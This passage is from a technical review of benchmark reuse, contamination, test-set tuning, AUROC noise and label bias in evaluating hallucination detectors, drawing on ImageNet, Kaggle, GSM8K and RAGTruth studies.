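| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
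| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

On CIFAR-10, the converted drop is about the same for the weakest and strongest models, which is what harder images alone would produce. If overfitting had grown over the years, the drop would have grown too. On ImageNet, the drop rises slightly with accuracy, which could be due to slight overfitting or to the new images varying more in difficulty.

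In another experiment, Recht and colleagues showed how easily the difficulty of a test set can change. For each candidate photograph, they recorded the share of crowd workers who agreed that it showed the object in question. They then built three versions of the ImageNet test set from the same candidates, all with correct labels. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower when they matched the original images' agreement rates, 3.2 points lower when they required at least 70% agreement, and 2.1 points higher when they chose the images with the highest agreement.

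*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching had made the new images harder. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's agreement rate from only about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. The original images had already passed a quality check, while the Flickr candidates included many unclear ones. A high estimate was therefore more likely to be too high for a candidate than for an original. With 40 workers per image, the average agreement rate was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurement had put the new ones slightly ahead. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Anyone who rebuilds a hallucination benchmark by matching items on a rough measure of difficulty could make the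 same mistake.

Some of the remaining points could be due to overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect overfitting that causes about the same drop in every model's score. They write that detecting it would require new test items randomly sampled from the same source as the old ones.

### Handwritten digits and Kaggle competitions

Yadav and Bottou (2019) came close to having such a sample in *Cold Case*. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1994, originally had 60,000 test images, but its creators released only 10,000 and the rest were later lost. Yadav and Bottou worked out how the creators had processed the scans and used this to regenerate the 50,000 missing digits. Nobody could have tuned a model on these digits, and they were prepared the same way as the released ones. The match isn't perfect, since only 48 writers produced almost half of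 the released images.

Error rates were slightly higher on the recovered digits. A version of the classic network LeNet-5 made errors on 0.82% of the released digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones. For the best model in the study, the rates were 0.24% and 0.32%. Both differences are a fraction of a percentage point, but each amounts to about a third more errors. When accuracy is near 100%, a slightly inflated score can leave out a large share of the remaining errors. The ranking hardly changed, and the best model on the released digits was also the best on the recovered ones.

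Yadav and Bottou explain why rankings stay reliable longer than scores when a test set is reused. If two classifiers are tested on the same digits, the digits that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, which removes much of the noise. Suppose that, out of 10,000 digits, one classifier gets 200 wrong and another gets 170 wrong, with 40 errors made only by the first and 10 only by the second. Even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence that the second is better. A single classifier's error rate becomes uncertain much sooner. After 50 experiments, the margin around the first classifier's 2% is already half a percentage point either way, too wide to separate it from the second's 1.7%. Both calculations assume that the researchers chose the comparisons in advance.

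Kaggle randomly splits each competition's test set into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, while the private part serves as a fresh test and decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If contestants had overfitted to the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public scores.

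In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores were nearly equal in almost every case. One competition drew 35,247 submissions without any visible gap. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting would do most harm, Roelofs and colleagues found some gaps of about one point. They also found large gaps more often than chance alone would produce, particularly among top submissions. They conclude that mild overfitting occurred in some competitions but didn't invalidate the results.

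Five competitions had larger average gaps. In one, on recognizing floor surfaces from a robot's sensors, the organizers confirmed that the split had not been random. Another had about 4,000 test items, but all were brain recordings from the same seven people. In each of the other three, the public or private part of the test set had between 90 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these five as cases of adaptive overfitting, although they note that very small test sets make it easier. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

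Forty of the competitions used AUROC, the usual measure for hallucination detectors. The pattern was similar, but Kaggle had released only total scores for these contests, so Roelofs and colleagues couldn't calculate error bars or separate overfitting from noise. Kaggle contestants can also lose the prize if they trust the public score too much. Detector developers may lack this reason to avoid overfitting, since researchers usually publish their score on the reused test set and face no private one.

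Researchers have generally read these results as reassuring. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, calls it deeply surprising that heavy reuse of ImageNet and Kaggle's public test sets did so little damage.

### Language models

An early replication with text gave a similar result. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) built new test sets for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark from 2016, and found no evidence of adaptive overfitting. All the models scored lower on the new sets, and the size of the drop depended strongly on where the new passages came from. Human readers, however, performed consistently on all the new sets.

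Large language models learn from text collected across the internet, which may include the test questions and their answers. This is called contamination, and it can inflate a score even if nobody has tuned anything to the test.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for both problems in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. Zhang and colleagues took care to make the two sets equally hard:

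- They matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers.
- They showed annotators four old problems and one new one. The annotators picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 of the old problems or 4.36 of the new ones.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models that couldn't have learned from GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

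Accuracy dropped by up to 8 points on the new problems. Most versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse, as did many little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, but the strongest models of the time showed almost no drop. Even an overfitted model could have real ability. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Contamination explained only part of this. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that it was in their training data, tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36. One of the most overfitted models, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, didn't assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about the correct reasoning.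 They also mention that developers may choose which version of a model to release by its benchmark score, which would be ordinary adaptive overfitting.

More recent evidence suggests that contamination has become worse for some models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, by having them answer benchmark questions and then keep writing. Some reproduced other questions from the same test set word for word, along with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The paper then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, taking it from first place to last, while two of the others lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points. The recalculation is harsh, since a model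 might have solved some of those items anyway, but it shows that a ranking can be unreliable when contamination affects one model much more than its competitors.

The same team compared models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on altered versions of those tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are weaker evidence of overfitting than the GSM1k results, because the alterations may also have made the tasks harder, and there was no uncontaminated model to check that against.

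None of the four models reproduced more than 0.3% of TriviaQA, which many detector papers use. This is mildly reassuring, but the test counted only exact copies of complete items. Contamination could especially affect white-box detectors. If a language model has memorized a benchmark's reference answers, its hidden states may differ between familiar and unfamiliar text, and a probe could use that difference to score well on that benchmark alone.

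### Tuning on the test set on purpose

A replication measures the combined effect of everything researchers did with a benchmark over the years. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert isolated one practice, tuning hyperparameters on the test set, by doing it themselves. Hyperparameters are settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. The accepted method is to choose them by accuracy on a separate validation set and use the test set only for the final score.

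The experiment covered five benchmarks, with eight models on each. Every run had four steps:

1. Split the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of hyperparameters and train the model once with each.
3. Pick the version with the best validation accuracy, and separately the version with the best test accuracy.
4. Compare the test accuracy of the two.

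Inflation is the difference in step 4. It can't be negative because both versions come from the same 30 runs. Training each model 30 times produced 36,000 trained models. In the table, inflation and noise are in percentage points, and noise is the standard deviation of a model's score across runs. The last two columns show how many of the eight models overtook a competitor.

| Benchmark | Test items per run | Inflation | Noise | Overtaking when one model is test-tuned | Overtaking when all are test-tuned |
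|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | 4 | 1 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 5 | 1 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 3 | 0 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | 5 | 0 |

Choosing models on the test set inflated scores least on the largest test set and most on the smallest. The inflation came from luck with particular test items. When Fregonara and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected, the versions chosen on the test set did no better than those chosen on the validation set, averaging 86.12% and 86.16% respectively.

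When every model was tuned on the test set, all of them gained similar amounts, and the rankings changed only by two swaps between neighbours whose scores were too close to tell apart. The winner stayed the same on all five benchmarks. When only one model was tuned on the test set, it overtook a competitor in 18 of 40 cases. On MNIST-1D, for example, the third-placed model rose from 63.6% to 64.8% and took first place. These rankings use averages over 30 runs. Within a single run, which is closer to what most papers publish, tuning every model on the test set reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models on average. Changing the random split reversed more of them, between 2.5 and 7.2.

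Fregonara and colleagues stress that the inflation was smaller than the noise in 35 of the 40 cases. That comparison is useful for judging the inflation's size, but inflation always raises a score, whereas noise can also lower it. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise but doesn't remove the inflation.

Ordinary tuning can also overfit to the validation set. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 40% of tuning runs, the search settled on settings that looked better on the validation data but did worse on outside data.

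### Reasons not to generalize

The test-tuning experiment used a weak form of adaptation. It gave each model only 30 trials of random search, in which the result of one trial does not influence the next. Fregonara and colleagues point out that methods that learn from earlier results, including a person adjusting settings by hand, could inflate scores more. Models trained directly on the test items reached between 98.9% and 100% accuracy, and the random search achieved at most 9.6% of that possible gain. Detector developers can also adjust more than hyperparameters, which gives them more ways to fit the test set.

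The reassuring result about rankings also depends on competitors having the same opportunities, which they don't always have. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers, let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories during the period they studied.

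They also tried the practice themselves by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so a gap of this size is unsurprising, but a company that could publish only the higher score would gain those places by luck. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Several members of the team work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Chatbot Arena, but anyone can check the arithmetic of picking the best of several noisy scores.

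Fresh test items don't prevent this kind of selection, which happens on Chatbot Arena even though its users write new prompts every day. They also don't stop developers from specializing in one style of question. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with more data from Chatbot Arena, its win rate on a test set of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. In a replication that used more prompts from the same users, that gain would look like real progress.

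None of these studies tested hallucination detectors, and the most reassuring results come from benchmarks that differ from those used for hallucination detection. CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST have at least 10,000 test images and at least ten possible answers per image, and most of the Kaggle contests kept their labels hidden. Many hallucination benchmarks have fewer items, only two possible answers and public labels. The closest match in this evidence is RTE, where a model has to judge whether one text follows from another, much as a detector judges whether a source supports an answer. RTE had about 500 test items per run, and tuning on the test set inflated scores the most there.

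## Calculating how much reuse could explain on a hallucination benchmark

Ordinary reuse of a 500-item hallucination benchmark could easily determine which of several good detectors ranks first, but it could not raise a useless detector's AUROC to 0.98. These conclusions come from a rough, new and unpublished calculation that combines a standard formula for the noise in an AUROC with a count of the detectors researchers have tried.

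### The standard error of AUROC

A detector's AUROC on a test set differs from its true AUROC because of chance in which items the set contains. The standard error is the typical size of this difference. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained how to calculate it for radiologists, who use AUROC to measure how well a reader of scans can tell diseased patients from healthy ones. For a true AUROC of $\theta$, with $n_w$ wrong and $n_c$ correct outputs in the test set,

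$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_w-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_w\,n_c}}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two randomly chosen wrong outputs both get higher scores than a randomly chosen correct one. $Q_2$ is the probability that one randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher score than two randomly chosen correct ones. The formula needs these terms because the pairs used to compute an AUROC share outputs. With 250 wrong and 250 correct outputs there are 62,500 pairs, and if they were independent, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.5 would be 0.002. But each output appears in 250 pairs, so one unusual score affects all of them, and the actual standard error is about thirteen times as large.

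$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ depend on how the scores are distributed, though only slightly. Hanley and McNeil suggest

$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}$$

which are exact for one family of distributions and slightly cautious for the others they tried. At $\theta = 0.5$ both equal $1/3$, so $Q_1-\theta^2$ and $Q_2-\theta^2$ are both $1/12$, and

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 + 2 \times 249/12}{62{,}500}} \approx 0.026$$

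At 0.9 the standard error falls to 0.014, and at 0.98 to 0.006. Halving it takes four times as many items.

A later paper, *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018), notes that the formula somewhat underestimates the variance and ignores ties. With 250 items of each kind, the paper's correction for the underestimate changes the standard error by less than half a per cent. Ties matter more for a detector that gives only a few different scores, such as a language model that answers yes or no.

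The formula closely matches a published interval for a real detector. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trained probes on the hidden states of a language model as it reads an answer it did not write. The best probe scored 0.894 on RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses, of which 34.9% contain hallucinations. For these numbers, the formula gives a standard error of 0.007 and a 95% interval from 0.880 to 0.908. The paper's interval, estimated by resampling the test items 10,000 times, is 0.881 to 0.907.

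### What 176 detectors could achieve by luck

Wizwand's table has an unlabelled column that appears to show roughly how many results researchers have published on each benchmark. It lists 176 for the HaluEval entry that MultiHaluDet leads, 99 for RAGTruth's test set and 621 for the larger of two TriviaQA entries. The TriviaQA number is a poor measure of reuse, because in most papers researchers generate and label their own answers to the questions.

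If 176 detectors were all no better than chance (a true AUROC of 0.5), their scores would differ only by luck. Assume those scores are independent and normally distributed. The highest of $k$ such scores is on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ standard deviations above the mean, or 3.2 for $k = 176$. With 500 items, the standard deviation is about 0.026, so the top score would average at most about $0.5 + 3.2 \times 0.026 = 0.58$.

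The majority-vote attack goes further because it combines the lucky guesses. An attacker can turn it into a detector by scoring each item by its number of votes for "hallucinated". By the earlier derivation, the average vote counts of wrong and correct items differ by $2\sqrt{2k/(\pi n)}$ standard deviations. Comparing two items adds the noise of both counts, so the AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(2\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

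For 176 submissions on 500 items, this is 0.75. The table repeats the calculation for the sizes of real test sets. It assumes equal numbers of wrong and correct items, except that the standard errors for RAGTruth use its actual share of hallucinations.

| Test items | Example | Standard error at 0.5 | Standard error at 0.9 | Best of 176 useless detectors | Majority vote of 176 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
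| 163 | a fifth of TruthfulQA's questions | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 500 | the worked example | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 2,700 | RAGTruth's test set | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | one answer to each HaluEval question | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The smallest size is realistic. For OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues kept a fifth of each dataset for testing, which left about 163 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, or fewer after they excluded abstentions.

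Reaching 0.98 by majority vote would take about 1,660 submissions on 500 items and 33,000 on 10,000 items. A cheat could get there with fewer submissions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, but wouldn't need to if the labels were public. Researchers who develop detectors in good faith use feedback far less efficiently than the attacker does. Reuse therefore doesn't explain a score of 0.98 on several thousand items unless the detector was already very good.

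The uncertainty about the number of attempts matters more for the attack than for simple luck. On 500 items, increasing the number of attempts from 176 to 621 would raise the best useless detector's score from 0.58 to 0.59, but the majority vote's score from 0.75 to 0.90.

Good detectors are much easier to misrank. Suppose 20 of them all have a true AUROC of 0.90 and make unrelated errors. On 500 items, the top one would typically score about 0.93 and the bottom one about 0.87, and their ranking on a leaderboard would be entirely due to luck. Hanley and McNeil calculated that to have an 80% chance of telling a true AUROC of 0.90 from one of 0.925, each detector needs 960 positive and 960 negative items, if the two are tested on separate items.

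Detectors on a leaderboard are usually tested on the same items, which removes much of the noise from a comparison, as it did for the handwritten digits. The sequel, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), shows how to adjust the standard error for this. For example, LettuceDetect, a detector that marks unsupported words, scored 0.864 on RAGTruth, and Rathmayr and colleagues raised this to 0.924 by averaging its scores with those of their probe. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.050 to 0.070, and it would have been about twice as wide with separate test sets of the same size. Sharing items helps more here than it usually would, because the combined detector includes LettuceDetect itself.

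### Choosing settings inside one paper

A single team can try far more variants than a leaderboard has entries. A probe might read any of 32 layers at any of five token positions, with ten combinations of training settings, which makes 1,600 versions. If all of them had a true AUROC of 0.9 and the team published the one with the best score on 500 test items, the expected gain would be at most

$$\sqrt{2 \ln 1600} \times 0.014 \approx 0.055$$

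On RAGTruth's test set the same search could add up to 0.027, and on 10,000 items 0.012.

These figures are upper limits, and the gains from real searches should be well below them. Probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, and luck that all the versions share doesn't affect which one scores highest. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of $\rho$, the gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce 0.055 to 0.017. Some versions are also better than others, so part of the gain from searching is real. The normal approximation also exaggerates upward luck when the true AUROC is close to 1. In Hanley and McNeil's simulations, measured AUROCs were skewed towards 0.5, and more so the closer the true value was to 1.

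Rathmayr and colleagues estimated how much choosing settings on the test set inflated their own score. They report that they scored about 944 configurations on RAGTruth's test set and used the results to choose the weight given to each detector in the average and the number of components to which they reduced the hidden states. For the estimate, they split the test set in half at random 400 times. Each time they picked the best of 84 combinations of weight and language model on one half and scored it on the other. The score on the first half overstated the AUROC by only 0.002 on average. With 84 unrelated detectors of equal quality, the overstatement could have been as high as about 0.026. The check covers 84 combinations rather than all 944, but it suggests that picking the best of many similar variants inflates the score only slightly.

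Rathmayr and colleagues also report F1, which is calculated at a fixed threshold and combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are right. Choosing the weight on the test set instead of using equal weights raised AUROC by 0.0004 but F1 by 0.016. Changing the weight shifts all the scores relative to the threshold, even when their order, which determines AUROC, hardly changes. This kind of tuning therefore matters more to a user who has to set a threshold than the AUROC figures suggest.

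In Alvi and colleagues' comparison table, MultiHaluDet beat the best earlier method by 13.2 points on TriviaQA with Mistral-7B. At an AUROC of 0.85, choosing among 1,600 unrelated versions on 500 items could add at most about 6.7 points, so lucky settings are an unlikely explanation for that lead even on a small test set. On HaluEval with the same model, the lead was 3.0 points. The same search could produce a lead of that size on 500 items, where it could add up to 3.7 points, but not on 10,000, where it could add only 0.8.

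### How detector papers choose a layer

The layer is often the most important setting of a probe. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for choosing it. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average AUROC over five question-answering datasets ranged from 0.603 to 0.725 depending on the rule. A team that picks a poor layer for a competitor's method can therefore lower that method's score by more than a lucky search would raise the team's own score.

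According to Wang and colleagues, most earlier work either fixed a layer in advance, often the middle one, or tested several. SAPLMA's developers, for example, tried five layers of a 32-layer model. Wang and colleagues' rule uses no correctness labels. It estimates how many dimensions the hidden states effectively occupy at each layer and picks an early peak in that number. On question answering, it matched choosing the layer with the lowest validation loss with Llama, at 0.725, and did slightly better with Mistral, at 0.853 to 0.846. On summaries its lead was larger, at 1.7 and 6.0 points.

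*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on probes that read the middle layers, uses the best-performing layer for each combination of method, language model, dataset and type of input. It does the same for the baselines to make the comparison fair, and describes no separate validation set for choosing the layer. But semantic entropy, one of its two baselines, has no layer to choose, so picking the best layer can help only the probes.

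Whether this matters depends on the size of the lead. With LLaMA-2 on WebQuestions, the version of Bhatnagar and colleagues' probe that reads only the question scored 80.8%, against 80.1% for semantic entropy. Even if all 5,785 labelled questions were test items, picking the best of 32 equally good and unrelated layers could add up to 1.5 points, so a lead of 0.7 is too small to rely on. On TriviaQA, the version that also reads the answer led by 7.7 points, about twice what the choice of layer could add on a test set of 1,000. When they tested the probe on datasets it hadn't trained on, they fixed the layer, because tuning it on the new dataset would have undermined the test.

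*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also reports the layer with the highest AUROC for every pair of model and dataset, after averaging over three random seeds. Averaging removes some of the luck in training, but it can't remove luck in the test items if the three runs share them. This problem doesn't undermine the paper's main comparison, since its probes beat methods based on repeated sampling by at least 0.367 in every case.

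Cross-validation on the training data makes test-set selection unnecessary. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared ways of choosing a layer across three language models and three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 items. Always using the middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941, and picking the best layer after seeing the results gave 0.952. Their method, LayerMix, ranks the layers by cross-validation within the training data, trains a probe on each of the top five and averages the predictions. It reached 0.954 and took about 35 seconds longer. Part of its advantage comes from averaging, so the comparison doesn't isolate the inflation from picking a layer after seeing the results. In a stricter version of the test, with the choices nested inside separate training folds, the inflation was at most 0.010.

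### Unequal tuning of baselines

A new method can show a misleading lead even if its team never tunes on the test set. If the team tunes its own method carefully but runs the competitor on default settings, the new method's score may be accurate while the competitor's is too low.

Lee and colleagues tested this directly. Their probes use strong regularization, a penalty on large weights that keeps a classifier from memorizing its training data. In one comparison on instruction-tuned models, they first ran the baselines with a much weaker penalty, then with the same penalty as their probes.

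| Method | AUROC, weaker penalty | AUROC, matched penalty | LayerMix's lead before | LayerMix's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, an earlier probe, on the last layer | 0.889 | 0.921 | 0.071 | 0.039 |
| Simple linear probe on the best layer | 0.935 | 0.957 | 0.025 | 0.003 |

LayerMix's score stayed at 0.960, but matching one setting raised the scores of SEP and of a simple probe on one well-chosen layer. This removed nearly half of LayerMix's lead over SEP and almost all of its lead over the probe. Both increases are larger than the inflation that Lee and colleagues found in their nested check.

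Regularization mattered even more for Rathmayr and colleagues. When they trained probes on the complete hidden states of four language models with the default penalty, AUROCs ranged from 0.786 to 0.851. When they chose the penalty using only the training data, the range rose to between 0.886 and 0.900, slightly above the recommended method's range. Anyone who ran these probes as a baseline with default settings could have blamed the method for low scores caused by too weak a penalty.

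Rathmayr and colleagues also compared their probe with asking the same language model whether the response contained anything unsupported. The model's answers scored between 0.418 and 0.728, at least 0.166 below the corresponding probe. But they wrote only one prompt and didn't tune it for any model, while their probe was trained on 15,090 labelled examples and developed through an extensive search. They say the lack of tuning could explain the result below chance, and they call the prompted scores a lower bound on what prompting could achieve.

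Some papers do tune baselines as thoroughly as their own methods. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) used the same search over classifier depth on HaluEval for all four baselines and the two proposed designs. The baselines' best average F1 scores were between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.79 and 0.82 for the proposed designs. The new designs were still ahead on the benchmark used for tuning, but only by a few points.

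*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* found the same asymmetry in its random-search experiment, where rankings held up when every model had the same advantage but often changed when only one did. To help judge whether a new detector had such an advantage, a reader can look for how many versions of it and of each baseline the team tried.

### Attempts that nobody counts

Papers rarely report how many times researchers tested against a benchmark. Wizwand lists 99 results for RAGTruth's test set, about a tenth of the number of configurations that Rathmayr and colleagues scored on it for one paper. Other teams may have tried more or fewer. Most discarded attempts leave no public trace, so the true number could be many times the published count.

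A fresh test set would make the count unnecessary, but no published study appears to have rebuilt HaluEval, TruthfulQA or RAGTruth by its original procedure and run existing detectors on the new items, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. Researchers later added labelled Llama3-8B responses to RAGTruth, but these come from a different language model, so lower detector scores on them could reflect the change of model.

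A check in *HaloScope* (2024) comes closer but is much weaker. Its developers tested the method on a different random quarter of the questions and found similar performance, with an AUROC of 76.39% on TruthfulQA. A quarter of TruthfulQA is about 204 questions, so the AUROC has a standard error of about 3 points if half the answers are wrong, and the check could have missed a few points of inflation. The redrawn questions also came from the same 817 that were available to the developers while they worked on the method.

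## Checking whether the labels are right

Tuning on a test set usually adds at most a few points to a detector's score, but the choice of labels can change it far more. Janiak and colleagues changed only the rule for deciding which answers were wrong, keeping the answers and the detector's ratings of them fixed, and the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584.

### How a program labels an answer

Many researchers label answers with a version of ROUGE called ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both the answer and the reference in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer has $a$ words and the reference has $r$ words, the usual version of the score is

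$$F_1 = \frac{2\ell}{a+r}$$

A cut-off turns the score into a label. Janiak and colleagues used 0.3, so any answer with a lower score counted as a hallucination.

In one of their examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The two texts share one word, so $\ell = 1$, $a = 12$ and $r = 1$, and the score is 2/13, or 0.15. This correct answer gets the label "hallucinated" because it is a full sentence. When the reference is a single word, every answer of six words or more scores below 0.3, even if it is correct. ROUGE-L can also pass wrong answers. If the reference is "24 episodes", the answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5.

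The cut-off varies between papers. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, list several that used 0.5, which would fail even a four-word answer to the question above. They found that the best cut-off depends on the dataset and on how wordy the answers are.

The main alternative is to have a second language model judge the answers. Janiak and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the reference and the answer, and asked it to label the answer correct, incorrect or refused. They counted refusals as hallucinations.

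### What changed when a judge replaced ROUGE

To compare both rules with human judgment, Janiak and colleagues had three people assess each of 200 answers that Mistral-7B gave to questions from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches. The published error rates fit a sample with 70 hallucinations and 130 correct answers. ROUGE and the judge each flagged 67 of the hallucinations, but the judge also flagged 24 correct answers and ROUGE flagged 100. Agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE. The team deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE probably does better on ordinary answers.

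They then scored six detectors under both sets of labels. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. The table shows the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, with answer length added as a seventh "detector".

| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
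| eRank | how spread out the hidden states are | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | agreement between the hidden states of several answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | how improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | how far several answers differ in meaning | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | uncertainty per word over several answers | 0.718 | 0.645 |
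| LogDet | another measure of spread in the hidden states | 0.628 | 0.508 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is for perplexity, the worst case among the six detectors. That percentage is a share of the lower score. As a share of the original score, the drop is 31%. Averaged over the three datasets, all six detectors scored lower with Mistral, but three scored slightly or moderately higher with Llama.

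The ranking of the six detectors also changed, with eRank first under the ROUGE labels and semantic entropy first under the judge's. Janiak and colleagues had adapted eRank for hallucination detection themselves, and they present it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead people who develop detectors.

Mistral's wordy answers explain much of the gap. Mistral was prompted to answer briefly but often wrote full sentences anyway. ROUGE labelled only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers as correct, while the judge accepted 39.0%. Adding five sample questions and answers to the prompt brought the answers closer to the format of the references. This reduced eRank's average loss from 13 points to 3 with Llama, but only from 15 to 13 with Mistral.

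### How a shared bias produces a high score

Because ROUGE tends to label long answers as wrong, a detector can score well by following length alone.

Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 60% of each group are correct. A detector that gives every long answer a high score and every short one a low score has a true AUROC of 0.5, because length has nothing to do with correctness here. Now suppose ROUGE labels every long answer as wrong and makes no mistakes on the short ones. It labels 30 answers as correct, all of them short, and 70 as wrong, of which 50 are long. A randomly chosen "wrong" answer is long in 50 cases out of 70, and then it scores higher than any "correct" one. In the other 20 cases the two tie. The measured AUROC is therefore

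$$\frac{50}{70} + \frac12 \cdot \frac{20}{70} \approx 0.86$$

Santilli and colleagues proved that any property that influences both the labelling errors and the detector's scores will bias the AUROC, upwards or downwards. They also compared seven labelling rules on four datasets and four language models. Answer length, used as a detector, competed well with real detectors when the labels came from word overlap, but it came last when they came from judges. Some detectors depend on length by construction. One common method multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, and because each is below 1, a longer answer looks less certain.

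The link to length is less obvious in other detectors. Janiak and colleagues found that EigenScore correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. They also repeated the sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers, which added no information. With ROUGE labels, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four.

Length is still a real but modest signal, since wrong answers tended to be longer even by the judge's labels. With sample answers in the prompt, the average length of several answers to a question had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, ahead of EigenScore at 0.694 and just behind semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama, it was behind both. The signal also depends on the prompt. When Janiak and colleagues asked for brief answers, the wrong ones were on average more than twice as long as the right ones. When they asked for detailed answers, accuracy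 fell from 69.7% to 60.4%, and right and wrong answers had almost identical average lengths.

### Other automatic metrics

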